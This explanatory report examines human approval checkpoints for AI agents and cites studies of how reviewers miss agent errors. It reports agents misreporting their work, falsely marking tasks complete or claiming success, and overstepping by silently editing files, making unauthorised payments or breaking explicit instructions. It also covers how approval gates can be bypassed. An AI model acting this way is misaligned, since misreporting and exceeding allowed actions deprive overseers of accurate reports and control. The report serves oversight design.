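# Human Checkpoints Between AI Output and Commitment: What They Guarantee and What They Miss

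## What is a human checkpoint between AI output and commitment?

A human checkpoint is a point in an AI system's work at which nothing further takes effect until a person approves, changes or rejects what the system proposes. Checkpoints have become common with the spread of AI agents, systems that pursue a task over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no settled definition of an agent. Most definitions include some independent planning and action towards a goal that a user has set. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes an agent from a chatbot, which answers a question. An agent plans, acts, observes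 the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person.

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to renew a contract with a packaging supplier. The agent finds last year's contract on a shared drive, reads the emails about new prices, drafts a new contract, edits the delivery clause and prepares an email to the supplier with the contract attached. The draft and the unsent email are proposals, meaning outputs or planned actions that have not yet taken effect. Commitment is the moment a proposal takes effect. Here, that is when the email is sent. In other work, it is when code enters a shared codebase, money leaves an account or a board adopts a report. If the software holds the email until the manager decides whether to send it, there is a checkpoint, and the manager is the reviewer.

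One run can contain several commitments. If the agent also changed the agreed price in the company's supplier database while drafting the email, that change took effect immediately, whatever the manager later decides about the email. Most steps are less consequential. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is rough because Claude classified the actions and saw each call in isolation.

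### Five forms of review

The manager could review the contract run at five different moments, and sees something different at each.

Before the agent starts, the manager can approve its plan, including which documents it will read, which template it will use and whom it will write to. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which the user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan before anything happens. Anthropic reports that users tend to want to exercise judgement most over the overall strategy. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of agent research, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later step. For example, a manager could rightly approve the plan "Draft the contract at the new prices", and the agent could still write 90 days for payment where the parties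 had agreed on 30.

While the agent works, it can ask permission for a single action, such as opening the finance folder or changing a record. Users often decide by type of action instead. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of the cases IMDA describes, reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for the session. Approval of a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) is permanent for the project or the command, so later commands of the same kind usually run under the earlier approval, although a suspicious variant can trigger a new request. If the agent asks every time, Zhu and Cai note, an operator who sees hundreds of tool calls may miss the one that matters. Permission is also poor evidence of what the user wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, recommends that tools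 separate what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended.

Once there is a draft, the manager can review the finished artefact (the document, code or report the work was meant to produce). *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software built around language models, lists this as a common pattern, in which a person inspects the results of the agent's actions before the agent commits them or continues. The manager can now find the wrong payment term but not the changed database entry, because the entry is not in the contract. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, advises teams to review code and approve actions as separate checks. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

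Final sign-off is the last decision before commitment, when someone approves sending a particular file to a particular address immediately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sketches a typical screen for it, with a plain summary of the email, a panel that gives the agent's reasons, and buttons to approve, reject or modify. The screen also shows that the agent will pause if nobody responds. For a short email, one click covers both artefact review and sign-off. In a larger organisation they are separate steps. A lawyer may read the draft on Monday and a director release it on Thursday, and if the agent has edited the text in between, neither has reviewed the version the supplier receives.

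Sampling takes place after the commitment, as when an auditor reads every twentieth contract a month later. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) studied a real arrangement of this type, in which tutors read the records of students' conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, Baum and Laux (2026) explain that such a review can change the system's future behaviour, for example through new settings or retraining, but cannot change a decision that has already taken effect. Sampling is therefore not a checkpoint in the strict sense, however careful the auditor.

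A review can happen days after the AI produces its output and still be a checkpoint, as long as it comes before commitment. If the company holds a week's contracts until someone has reviewed them all, the reviewer can still stop any of them. A question that appears one second after an irreversible email has gone comes too late, and Zhu and Cai call that notification rather than control. Sampling is still useful for a different purpose, because it lets the company estimate how many errors its checkpoints miss.

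### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of human review often distinguish between a human *in* the loop, whose input the work waits for, and a human *on* the loop, who watches the work go ahead and may step in. Baum and Laux define the difference more exactly, by what the process does without the person. Someone is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. Someone is on the loop if the process produces its decision by default but they can prevent, modify or override it. Baum and Laux compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch.

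Two similar rules can differ in whether they create a checkpoint. On the scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. If the manager is at lunch when a contract is ready to send, the contract waits at level 5 but goes out at level 6 when the time expires, so only level 5 creates a checkpoint. In the same run, the manager can be in the loop for sending the contract, which requires approval, and on the loop for drafting it, which proceeds unless the manager interrupts.

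A gate does not guarantee scrutiny. A person who clicks "approve" every time without judgement is in the loop by this definition, and Baum and Laux argue that an attentive person on the loop may give better protection. Many users move toward monitoring on the loop as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% among new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to active monitoring, which is plausible, but a count of interruptions cannot establish whether people interrupted at the right moments. The same study reports that 73% of tool calls appear to have a human in the loop "in some way", a much looser standard than a gate.

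The phrase is loose partly because of its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three traditions, including aviation, where the human supervises an automated system and must prevent harm when it fails, and the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) separated weapons that select targets and deliver force only on a human command (in the loop) from those that do so under an operator who can override them (on the loop). A machine can change category without a change in hardware. Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on whether to engage.

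In machine learning, the human supplies feedback, for instance by labelling the examples a system is least certain about, and no consequential action has to depend on the answer. The user of an agent can have all three roles at once. Their click authorises the supplier email, is supposed to prevent a mistake, and may later serve as training data.

### Catch rate, false rejection rate and base rate

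Three rates describe how well a checkpoint sorts proposals. The base rate is the share of all proposals that are wrong or harmful before any check. The catch rate is the share of those proposals that the checkpoint stops, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound proposals that it stops. A proposal that the reviewer sends back for changes counts as stopped. The table uses invented figures: 1,000 proposals, a base rate of 5%, a catch rate of 80% and a false rejection rate of 10%.

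| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the checkpoint | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Committed | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The check lowers the faulty share from 5% of proposals to about 1.2% of commitments (10 of 865). However, about 70% of the proposals it stops (95 of 135) are sound. In general, if *b* is the base rate of faulty proposals, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate, the faulty share of commitments is *b*(1 − *c*) / [*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

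The base rate of faulty proposals has a large effect on what the reviewer experiences. Suppose the agent improves until only 1% of its proposals are faulty, while the reviewer stays as good as before. Out of 1,000 proposals, the reviewer now stops 8 of the 10 faulty ones and 99 of the 990 sound ones, so only about one stop in thirteen is justified. Someone who approved everything without looking would be right 99% of the time.

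No rate is informative on its own. A reviewer who rejects every proposal, for example, has a perfect catch rate. IMDA suggests that organisations track the override rate, which is how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, because a low rate may indicate rubber-stamping. But if only 1% of an agent's proposals are bad, a flawless reviewer would also override only 1% of them.

### Automation bias

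The catch rate depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, cites a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers both omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automated system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow the system's advice although it is wrong. The manager makes an omission error by overlooking a missing liability clause that the agent did not flag. It is a commission error to accept the agent's statement that the agreed payment term is 90 days when the supplier's email, open on the desk, gives 30.

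Research on the bias began in aviation and healthcare, well before language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence that it persists with AI, including in medical diagnosis, and adds that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Reviewers at a checkpoint are normally in this position, because they start from the agent's proposal.

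### How agents change the reviewer's task

Automation bias would matter even if the reviewer had only one number to check. Earlier AI systems often gave the reviewer a single prediction or risk score. Agents have changed the reviewer's task in three ways.

One is the number of steps, since the supplier contract may involve dozens of searches, readings and edits, produced faster than the manager can follow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that humans cannot approve each action as chains of actions grow longer and more complex, and calls for human decisions at defined points instead. In current use, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. When requests do reach a person, that person may scrutinize them less as they accumulate, a problem known as approval fatigue.

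A contract, long report or program also has no single correct version to compare it against. Two competent lawyers would draft the delivery clause differently, so it is only weak evidence of a fault if the clause differs from what the reviewer would have written. Fluent wording is also weak evidence that the clause is sound. The reviewer has to judge whether the text serves its purpose, which requires knowing about the supplier and the earlier negotiations, and the approval screen may not show that information.

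Finally, agents act on outside systems. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent may silently edit or delete files, make unauthorised payments or expose private data while producing its result. They add that an agent's own report can conceal failures. The manager therefore has to check the supplier database itself to know whether it is still correct.

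## What does a checkpoint guarantee by its construction?

Even if the reviewer clicks without reading, a soundly built checkpoint guarantees that no proposal takes effect without a decision, that each decision has an identifiable author and a record, and that there is time to stop the proposal. Software can secure all of this. The rest of what a company expects from a checkpoint, such as a purchasing manager noticing a wrong payment term in a contract, depends on the reviewer's attention, which software cannot secure.

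*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the word "prescript" for a rule of this type, which someone must follow before gaining access and which introduces "an opportunity for human judgment".

The guarantees fail if the software has gaps. This matters for many systems, since *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask for approval while the agent runs.

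### Every path to the effect

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. For a checkpoint, this means the agent can send the email, change the database or pay money only through the component that holds proposals for review. If any path bypasses that component, proposals that take it are committed without a decision, author or record, and the manager doesn't notice because no request appears.

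A checkpoint can be designed to cover only some of an AI system's actions. Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write tools* describes a workplace assistant that pauses before it creates or updates data in another system, but only in interactive sessions of the web app. Its behaviour in Slack and Microsoft Teams is unchanged, so a company that tested only the web app could be wrong to conclude that every change waits for approval. The same problem arises when an agent passes part of a task to a second agent. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its agent toolkit, approval in that toolkit covers the whole run, including the tools of agents that the first one calls.

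An agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt to ask first, so such an instruction is not a gate. In *Beyond Autonomy*, Pan and Hou (2026) describe a business platform where every effect has to go through one gateway. On 537 real tasks, 0.5% of high-risk operations still ran without any review, including review by a second AI model, compared with 12.8% for a single agent without such controls. This is probably because the platform also decides how much review each task needs, and it initially put about 3.4% of tasks in the wrong tier. The unreviewed rate was 1.2% in the lightest tier and zero in the strictest. Even if every call passes through a gateway, the gateway stops only the calls that some rule marks as risky.

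*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends that fixed rules make the final decision on risk, because a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent could be misled by it into rating a request as harmless.

Standing permissions weaken mediation more gradually. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, as an "always allow" button does. Wang and colleagues observe that such clicks keep widening what an agent may do, with no principled way to narrow it again. AWS advises companies to limit each grant to a specific command or resource and to keep it revocable. A user who switches off all prompts loses the guarantee for every later step.

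### The action approved and the action run

An approval is only useful if it applies to the action that then runs. *ADR-132* (2026), a design record for agent software in the TYPO3 website system, describes a case where this failed. One of two interfaces sent back only the run's identifier and a yes or no, so its approval could apply to a proposal it had never displayed.

The other interface did compare what the operator had seen with what was pending, but too early. Suppose two managers open the same request. The first approves it, and the agent continues until it stops with a different proposal. If the second manager then clicks "approve" on the old screen, the click could approve the new proposal.

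The repair uses a digest, a short fingerprint that the software computes from the pending calls and sends with the decision. The software first claims the run so that nobody else can decide on it, then loads the current proposal and compares fingerprints. If the fingerprint is missing or doesn't match, nothing runs and the operator has to review the current proposal.

A fingerprint protects only what it covers. In the contract run, the call to send the email might contain only the attachment's filename. If someone edits that file between approval and sending, the call and its fingerprint stay the same, but the supplier receives a different text. To detect the edit, the fingerprint would have to cover the attachment's contents too.

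LangChain, which makes software for building agents, warns developers about another mismatch. Developers can write a rule that determines which calls need review, and that rule runs again when the agent resumes. If the result is reversed the second time, the tool can run regardless of the reviewer's decision, even if it was a rejection.

### Silence, missing records and restarts

If nobody answers, the proposal must not go ahead. This follows from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which access requires explicit permission. They reasoned that a fault in such a mechanism tends to deny access, which people notice quickly, whereas a fault in a mechanism that only lists forbidden actions tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed.

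Products differ in what they do when a reviewer doesn't respond. LangChain's software waits indefinitely. AWS considers this a design fault because work stalls. It recommends a time limit, followed by a second reviewer and then a fallback that typically blocks the operation. Both approaches preserve the guarantee. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists "proceed with safe default" as an option after a timeout, which is compatible with a checkpoint only if the default leaves the proposal uncommitted.

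A failure to store the decision should have the same result as silence, at least for actions that change something. The other defect in the TYPO3 software was that if it could not save an approval, it logged a warning and continued, so a destructive action could run with no record of who had authorised it. The developers changed this so that an action that writes data runs only if the approval is on record. They made an exception for refusals, which take effect even if they cannot be saved, because otherwise a dangerous proposal would remain open for someone else to approve.

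AWS recommends that the record include the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the answer, the operation and the decision. In one of its designs, reviewers use a separate approval application that holds the credentials and passes their answers to the workflow. A company using this design needs both the application's log and the workflow's history to establish who decided. Even a complete log identifies only an account, so it can't show which person decided if staff share a login.

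The pending proposal also has to survive a restart, since a reviewer may take days to answer. DataRobot's *Human in the loop (LangGraph + DRAgent)* explains that DataRobot agents cannot resume a paused run without a component for saving state. If the run is lost, nothing commits, but the reviewer may be answering a request that no longer exists, and restarting the task may produce a different proposal. LangChain recommends permanent storage for real use and in-memory storage only for testing. According to OpenAI's *Results and state*, an interrupted run in its toolkit returns a saved snapshot instead of a final answer, and the application passes this snapshot back after the decision.

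### Where the reviewer's facts come from

A reviewer who reasons correctly from false information can still make the wrong decision. Software should therefore copy the facts on the approval screen from the pending call and the affected systems, rather than rely on the agent's account of them. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes personal-agent software whose approval requests contain the tool's name, the proposed arguments and a rationale. The software can copy the name and arguments directly from the call, but a rationale such as "renewal on the agreed terms" is the agent's own account, so the manager still has to check it against the supplier's email.

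Agents' accounts can often be wrong. In *Beyond Autonomy*, Pan and Hou removed the component that inspected results after execution and found that 15.1% of the tasks agents had marked complete were incomplete. Some had missing links between records, and others had stopped partway. If the next approval depends on such a task, the reviewer starts with false information. A better source is a dry run, in which the tool itself computes what would change without making the changes.

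### One request from start to finish

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes the whole sequence for a work-order system with 85 tools. Suppose an agent for a retail chain proposes to publish a notice about opening hours in 40 stores. The software checks that the call is well formed, that the role may use this tool, and that the stores are in the role's area.

Next the software scores the risk. Each tool has a base level from 0 (low) to 3 (critical). The software adds a point for each of several circumstances, including more than ten affected entities, a batch of more than five items, and an irreversible action. It subtracts a point if the action affects a single entity and another if the action stays within the user's own store. A total of 2 or more requires approval. If the publishing tool has a base level of 1, the notice scores at least 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so it needs approval.

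Even an irreversible action with a high-risk tool (base level 2) scores only 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1 when it affects one item in the user's own store, a score too low to require approval. Such an action stops for approval only if developers have marked the tool itself as requiring it, as they did for 20 of the 85 tools.

Once the notice has stopped, the software saves a snapshot with the tool's name, the parameters, the 40 stores and the risk assessment, and sends a request to the designated approver. The agent is told that approval is pending and may work on other tasks. If the approver agrees, the software restores the snapshot and runs that exact call, without having the agent regenerate it. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reasons. An identifying key prevents a repeated call from publishing the notice twice within 24 hours. After the call runs, tools with a verification step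 reread the affected data and compare it with the user's request.

The snapshot fixes the parameters, but the facts behind them can change while the software waits for approval. If one of the 40 stores closes before the approver says yes, the software will publish the notice as written, even though it is out of date.

### Confirming a proposal or changing it

At the simplest checkpoint, a person can only confirm or reject an action. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* compares this with "return of control", using the example of an assistant that books leave. With simple confirmation, an employee who has asked for three days off sees the request and confirms or rejects it, and the agent executes it if confirmed. With return of control, the agent hands the prepared request to the surrounding application, which shows it to the employee in an editable form.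 The employee may notice that the leave starts on a Sunday and correct the date before submitting the form, and the application then executes the request.

Return of control suits the supplier contract better, because the manager can change 90 days to 30 instead of rejecting the draft and hoping that the next one is right. But a company that allows edits has to validate the edited version. In AWS's example, the agent has checked a request for three days against a balance of five. If the employee changes the three to 100, that check no longer applies, and only the application's own rules can stop the request.

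LangChain also advises reviewers to keep edits small, because a large change may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the tool several times. Its software has a "respond" option for answering an agent's questions, and the agent treats the answer as a successful result from the tool. This includes an answer such as "do not send this", so a reviewer who wants to refuse an action needs the "reject" option instead.

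### Separation of duties and the two-person rule

Organisations divided authority long before they had AI agents. Under separation of duties, different people carry out different parts of a transaction, so the employee who orders goods does not also approve the payment. The two-person rule requires two people to authorise the same act. Saltzer and Schroeder list this idea among their design principles as "separation of privilege", and credit R. Needham with pointing out its relevance to computer systems in 1973. Their examples are a bank's safe-deposit box that needs two keys and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to defeat the protection.

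A checkpoint applies the same idea by letting the agent propose and a person approve. How much this separates the two roles depends on who approves. If the manager who asked for the renewal also approves the contract, the check can catch the agent's mistakes but offers little protection against the manager's own. AWS distinguishes applications whose user is also the approver from workflows with a separate reviewer, and allows for several reviewers on higher-risk operations. A second reviewer adds less if both reviewers rely on the same faulty summary.

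### Effects before and after the gate

The guarantee "no commitment without approval" covers only the effects that the gate holds back. In the contract run, the agent changed the agreed price in the supplier database before it asked about the email. Steps that look like preparation can have effects too. If the agent sends the draft to an outside translation service, the new prices leave the company before the manager sees any request.

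The pause can cause such effects to repeat. When a LangChain agent resumes, it restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. A step that orders a courier and then asks for approval of the contract could order two couriers, the first before anyone approved the contract.

Leaks reduce the share of faulty proposals that a checkpoint stops. In the earlier example with 50 faulty proposals, a reviewer with a catch rate of 80% stopped 40. If a fifth of the faulty proposals take effect before they reach the gate, the same reviewer stops only 32 of the remaining 40, and 18 take effect instead of 10. In general, if a share *q* of faulty proposals leaks out early, a reviewer with a catch rate of *c* at the gate stops a share *c*(1 − *q*) of all faulty proposals.

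Splitting a task into several approvals can leave it half done. LangChain's software can present each call for separate approval, so a reviewer can approve the database change and reject the email. The database then contains a price that the supplier has never received. The TYPO3 software applies one decision to all pending calls, which avoids this but forces the reviewer to reject sound calls along with a faulty one.

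After the gate, correcting a mistake depends on whether someone can reverse the effect. If the manager approves a wrong database entry, a colleague can correct it the next day, although orders placed in the meantime may carry the wrong price. An email is harder to take back, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts sending one in a middle category, where the agent goes ahead, notifies the user and lets them undo it. Anthropic, in its count of agent actions, classed an email to a customer as irreversible. Undo works if the mail program delays the message. Once the contract has reached the supplier, the manager can only send a correction, and the supplier may already have signed.

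## Which errors in a single piece of work do reviewers catch, and which do they miss?

Reviewers usually notice errors that make a test fail, and they often notice when an agent has done something other than what they asked for. They are much worse at finding silent defects, which are errors in work that looks complete and passes the available tests. In three sets of experiments published in 2026, people missed roughly half of these errors and often felt confident about the faulty work. A reviewer could have found each error by examining one piece of work, unlike a fault that shows only across several steps.

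### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. All knew at least basic Python, and most rated themselves intermediate. The researchers controlled the agent's first output so that each participant received correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two, and code that visibly failed in two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. The code had to pass automated checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

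In one task, the agent wrote a function to total a member's charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges. The visibly faulty version returned an empty result, so the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. The version with the silent defect passed the checks, but it left out refunds instead of subtracting them. A member who had paid $100 and received $100 back would still have a total of $100 instead of zero.

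Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They readily recognised the visible failures, but this is weak evidence of their vigilance, because a comment described what was wrong and they could not hand in a task while its checks were failing.

The 39% is an average over six defects that differed greatly in difficulty, so six other defects could have produced a very different average. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund defect, but only one fixed a defect in code that merges overlapping class times. The agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so the code merged two classes in the same room if the second began exactly when the first ended.

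### Where the review broke down

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the required checks of the agent's work, but often the extra checks could not have exposed the defect.

In the refund task, a participant could rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to check its code, but neither check would necessarily involve a refund. Testing a cancelled charge took more thought, but it would miss the error because the code handled cancellations correctly. Testing a charge with an equal refund would give the wrong total, but the participant still had to realise that the total should be zero, correct the code and test it again. Reading the code closely could also reveal the mistake.

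Dissanayake and colleagues traced every silent-defect task through these stages:

| How the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but with no specific risk in mind | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |
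| Fixed the defect | 28 |
| Total | 71 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant never tested a specific requirement. Some had left that work to the agent too, for instance by asking it to handle edge cases or write the tests. Dissanayake and colleagues think this can be useful, depending on whether the person understands what the tests cover. One participant found a defect after noticing that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, although the requirements mentioned mixed case.

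The four participants who recognised a defect but failed to fix it would have done better at an ordinary checkpoint, where a reviewer can reject work without repairing it. Counting those cases as catches raises the catch rate from 39% to 45%.

### Confidence, time and skill

Participants' confidence gave almost no indication that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the solution met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed a defect than when they missed one.

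Reviewers' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, at least when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings were not necessarily more thorough than those who gave themselves low ones, so a company could not use these ratings to compare its reviewers.

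Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference must be the time spent on the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they found the defect (62% against 43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking, though the keyboard record cannot confirm it.

Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at finding the agent's mistakes.

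A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This result is fragile because the 11 tasks came from only six people, and over the whole experiment participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

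Learning their own results may have helped participants more. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. In the second half, more of their checks exposed the defect and they interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. Some of the improvement could come from practice or suspicion. One participant recalled thinking, after failing a task, that there "might be a trap". Average confidence hardly changed.

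A larger experiment also found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. Some researchers have proposed that developers review assertions instead of whole programs because assertions are much shorter. Participants correctly accepted 74% of the correct assertions but recognised only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They took 123 seconds on average to recognise an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake. They did not have to repair anything, so this difference supports the idea that finding an error takes longer than missing it, though the gap is much smaller than in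 the other experiment.

These figures correspond to a catch rate of 49% and a false rejection rate of 26%. If 5% of proposals were faulty and a checkpoint had these rates, 3.5% of the proposals it approved would still be faulty, and about nine in ten of those it rejected would be sound.

### Why a reasonable-looking process misleads

Kaufman and Murali also showed participants a short written explanation with most of the assertions. Explanations did not improve accuracy overall. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required led to worse judgements than exact ones, and people felt more confident with them than with no explanation.

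An agent's trace, the record of its steps, tool calls and stated reasons, is a longer explanation with similar problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use traces to check Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and can run code. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two.

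In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it with its normal trace. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times in a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common fault, which affected six participants, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six noticed, but none of those three arrived at the correct answer. With a simple pizza order, only one of nine attempts went wrong. The participant believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart when the cart contained two.

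Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written account with links to screenshots, and a specification listing the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. People judged whether the answers to finished tasks were right. They identified wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written account and 65% with the specification. They identified right answers 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the display. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

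People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the process seemed sensible. One wrote that it "looks quite reasonable" and that they might have followed a similar one.

This reasoning fails because a correct run and a faulty run can look the same in outline. In the aquarium task, a sensible outline is to find the pass and ticket prices, work out the cost of tickets for four visits, and compare. The outline is the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it. Suppose an agent takes sensible-looking steps in 95% of its correct runs and 90% of its faulty ones. Seeing such steps then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 95/90, or about 1.06, so the reviewer learns almost nothing but may feel that they have checked the work.

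An outline is more useful when the agent has left out a step. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had skipped a required check of whether a review's author had a child.

In the third study, which had 12 new participants, the researchers added requirements and assumptions to the normal trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the normal trace and four with the redesigned one, and half of each set were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

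| | Normal trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The redesign did not help people catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the two right answers that people had rejected with the normal trace. With so few participants, the time saving is uncertain too, and its 95% confidence interval includes no effect. The interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes no effect.

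The display's green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. A tick appeared when the agent reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, even if it had not, so the agent's own claim looked like a separate check. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference between the two displays.

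### What developers use in place of a full check

Developers rely on similar signs in their daily work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents professionally, most with seven or more years of programming experience. Few followed the agent's actions while it worked. The developers put most of their effort into planning beforehand and reviewing the result, and had developed shortcuts for the review.

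Several developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work. They put a lot of effort into drafting the plan with the agent, then judged the result largely by that plan. One said they looked at the plan and did not care what the agent did in between. This saves time if the agent follows the plan correctly, but reviewers cannot tell from the plan whether it did.

Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, and the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted, nobody would need to read the code. This argument holds for the refund defect, which a test that included a refund would have caught. But it depends on someone noticing when a test is missing or wrong, and the programmers in the assertion experiment recognised only about half of the wrong assertions they saw.

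Developers also took shortcuts by skimming the code or the agent's summary for anything odd, and by trusting the agent in areas they did not know. One developer reviewed every line of a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and then released it. The lines "looked legit", but a newcomer to a language has little basis for that judgement.

Not everyone worked this way. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer's knowledge of the code to make decisions. Another reviewed an agent's changes to existing software more strictly than a person's. Developers were more relaxed about prototypes, where a mistake does little harm. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. We cannot tell from their interviews how many errors get through, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at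 the same company.

### What reviewers do catch

On GitHub, AI agents submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or refuse. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 pull requests in which agents tried to fix software, and found that failing tests and incomplete fixes were common among those that maintainers did not merge. A reviewer can see most of these faults without guessing where to look.

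People also notice when the work conflicts with what they wanted. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent. In 38% of these episodes the agent had broken an explicit instruction, for example by turning a minimal database change into a full migration. In 27% it had misread what the developer meant, as when one agent took a request for pagination to mean endless scrolling instead of separate pages. In 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by saying it had succeeded when it had not. An episode could belong to more than one category.

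Faulty code accounted for 18% of the episodes, but this does not mean that agents write faulty code less often than they break instructions, because Tang and colleagues could count only errors that developers noticed and mentioned to the agent. A developer who asked for a minimal change can see at once that the agent has rewritten half the database, but one who doesn't notice that the code ignores a refund won't mention it.

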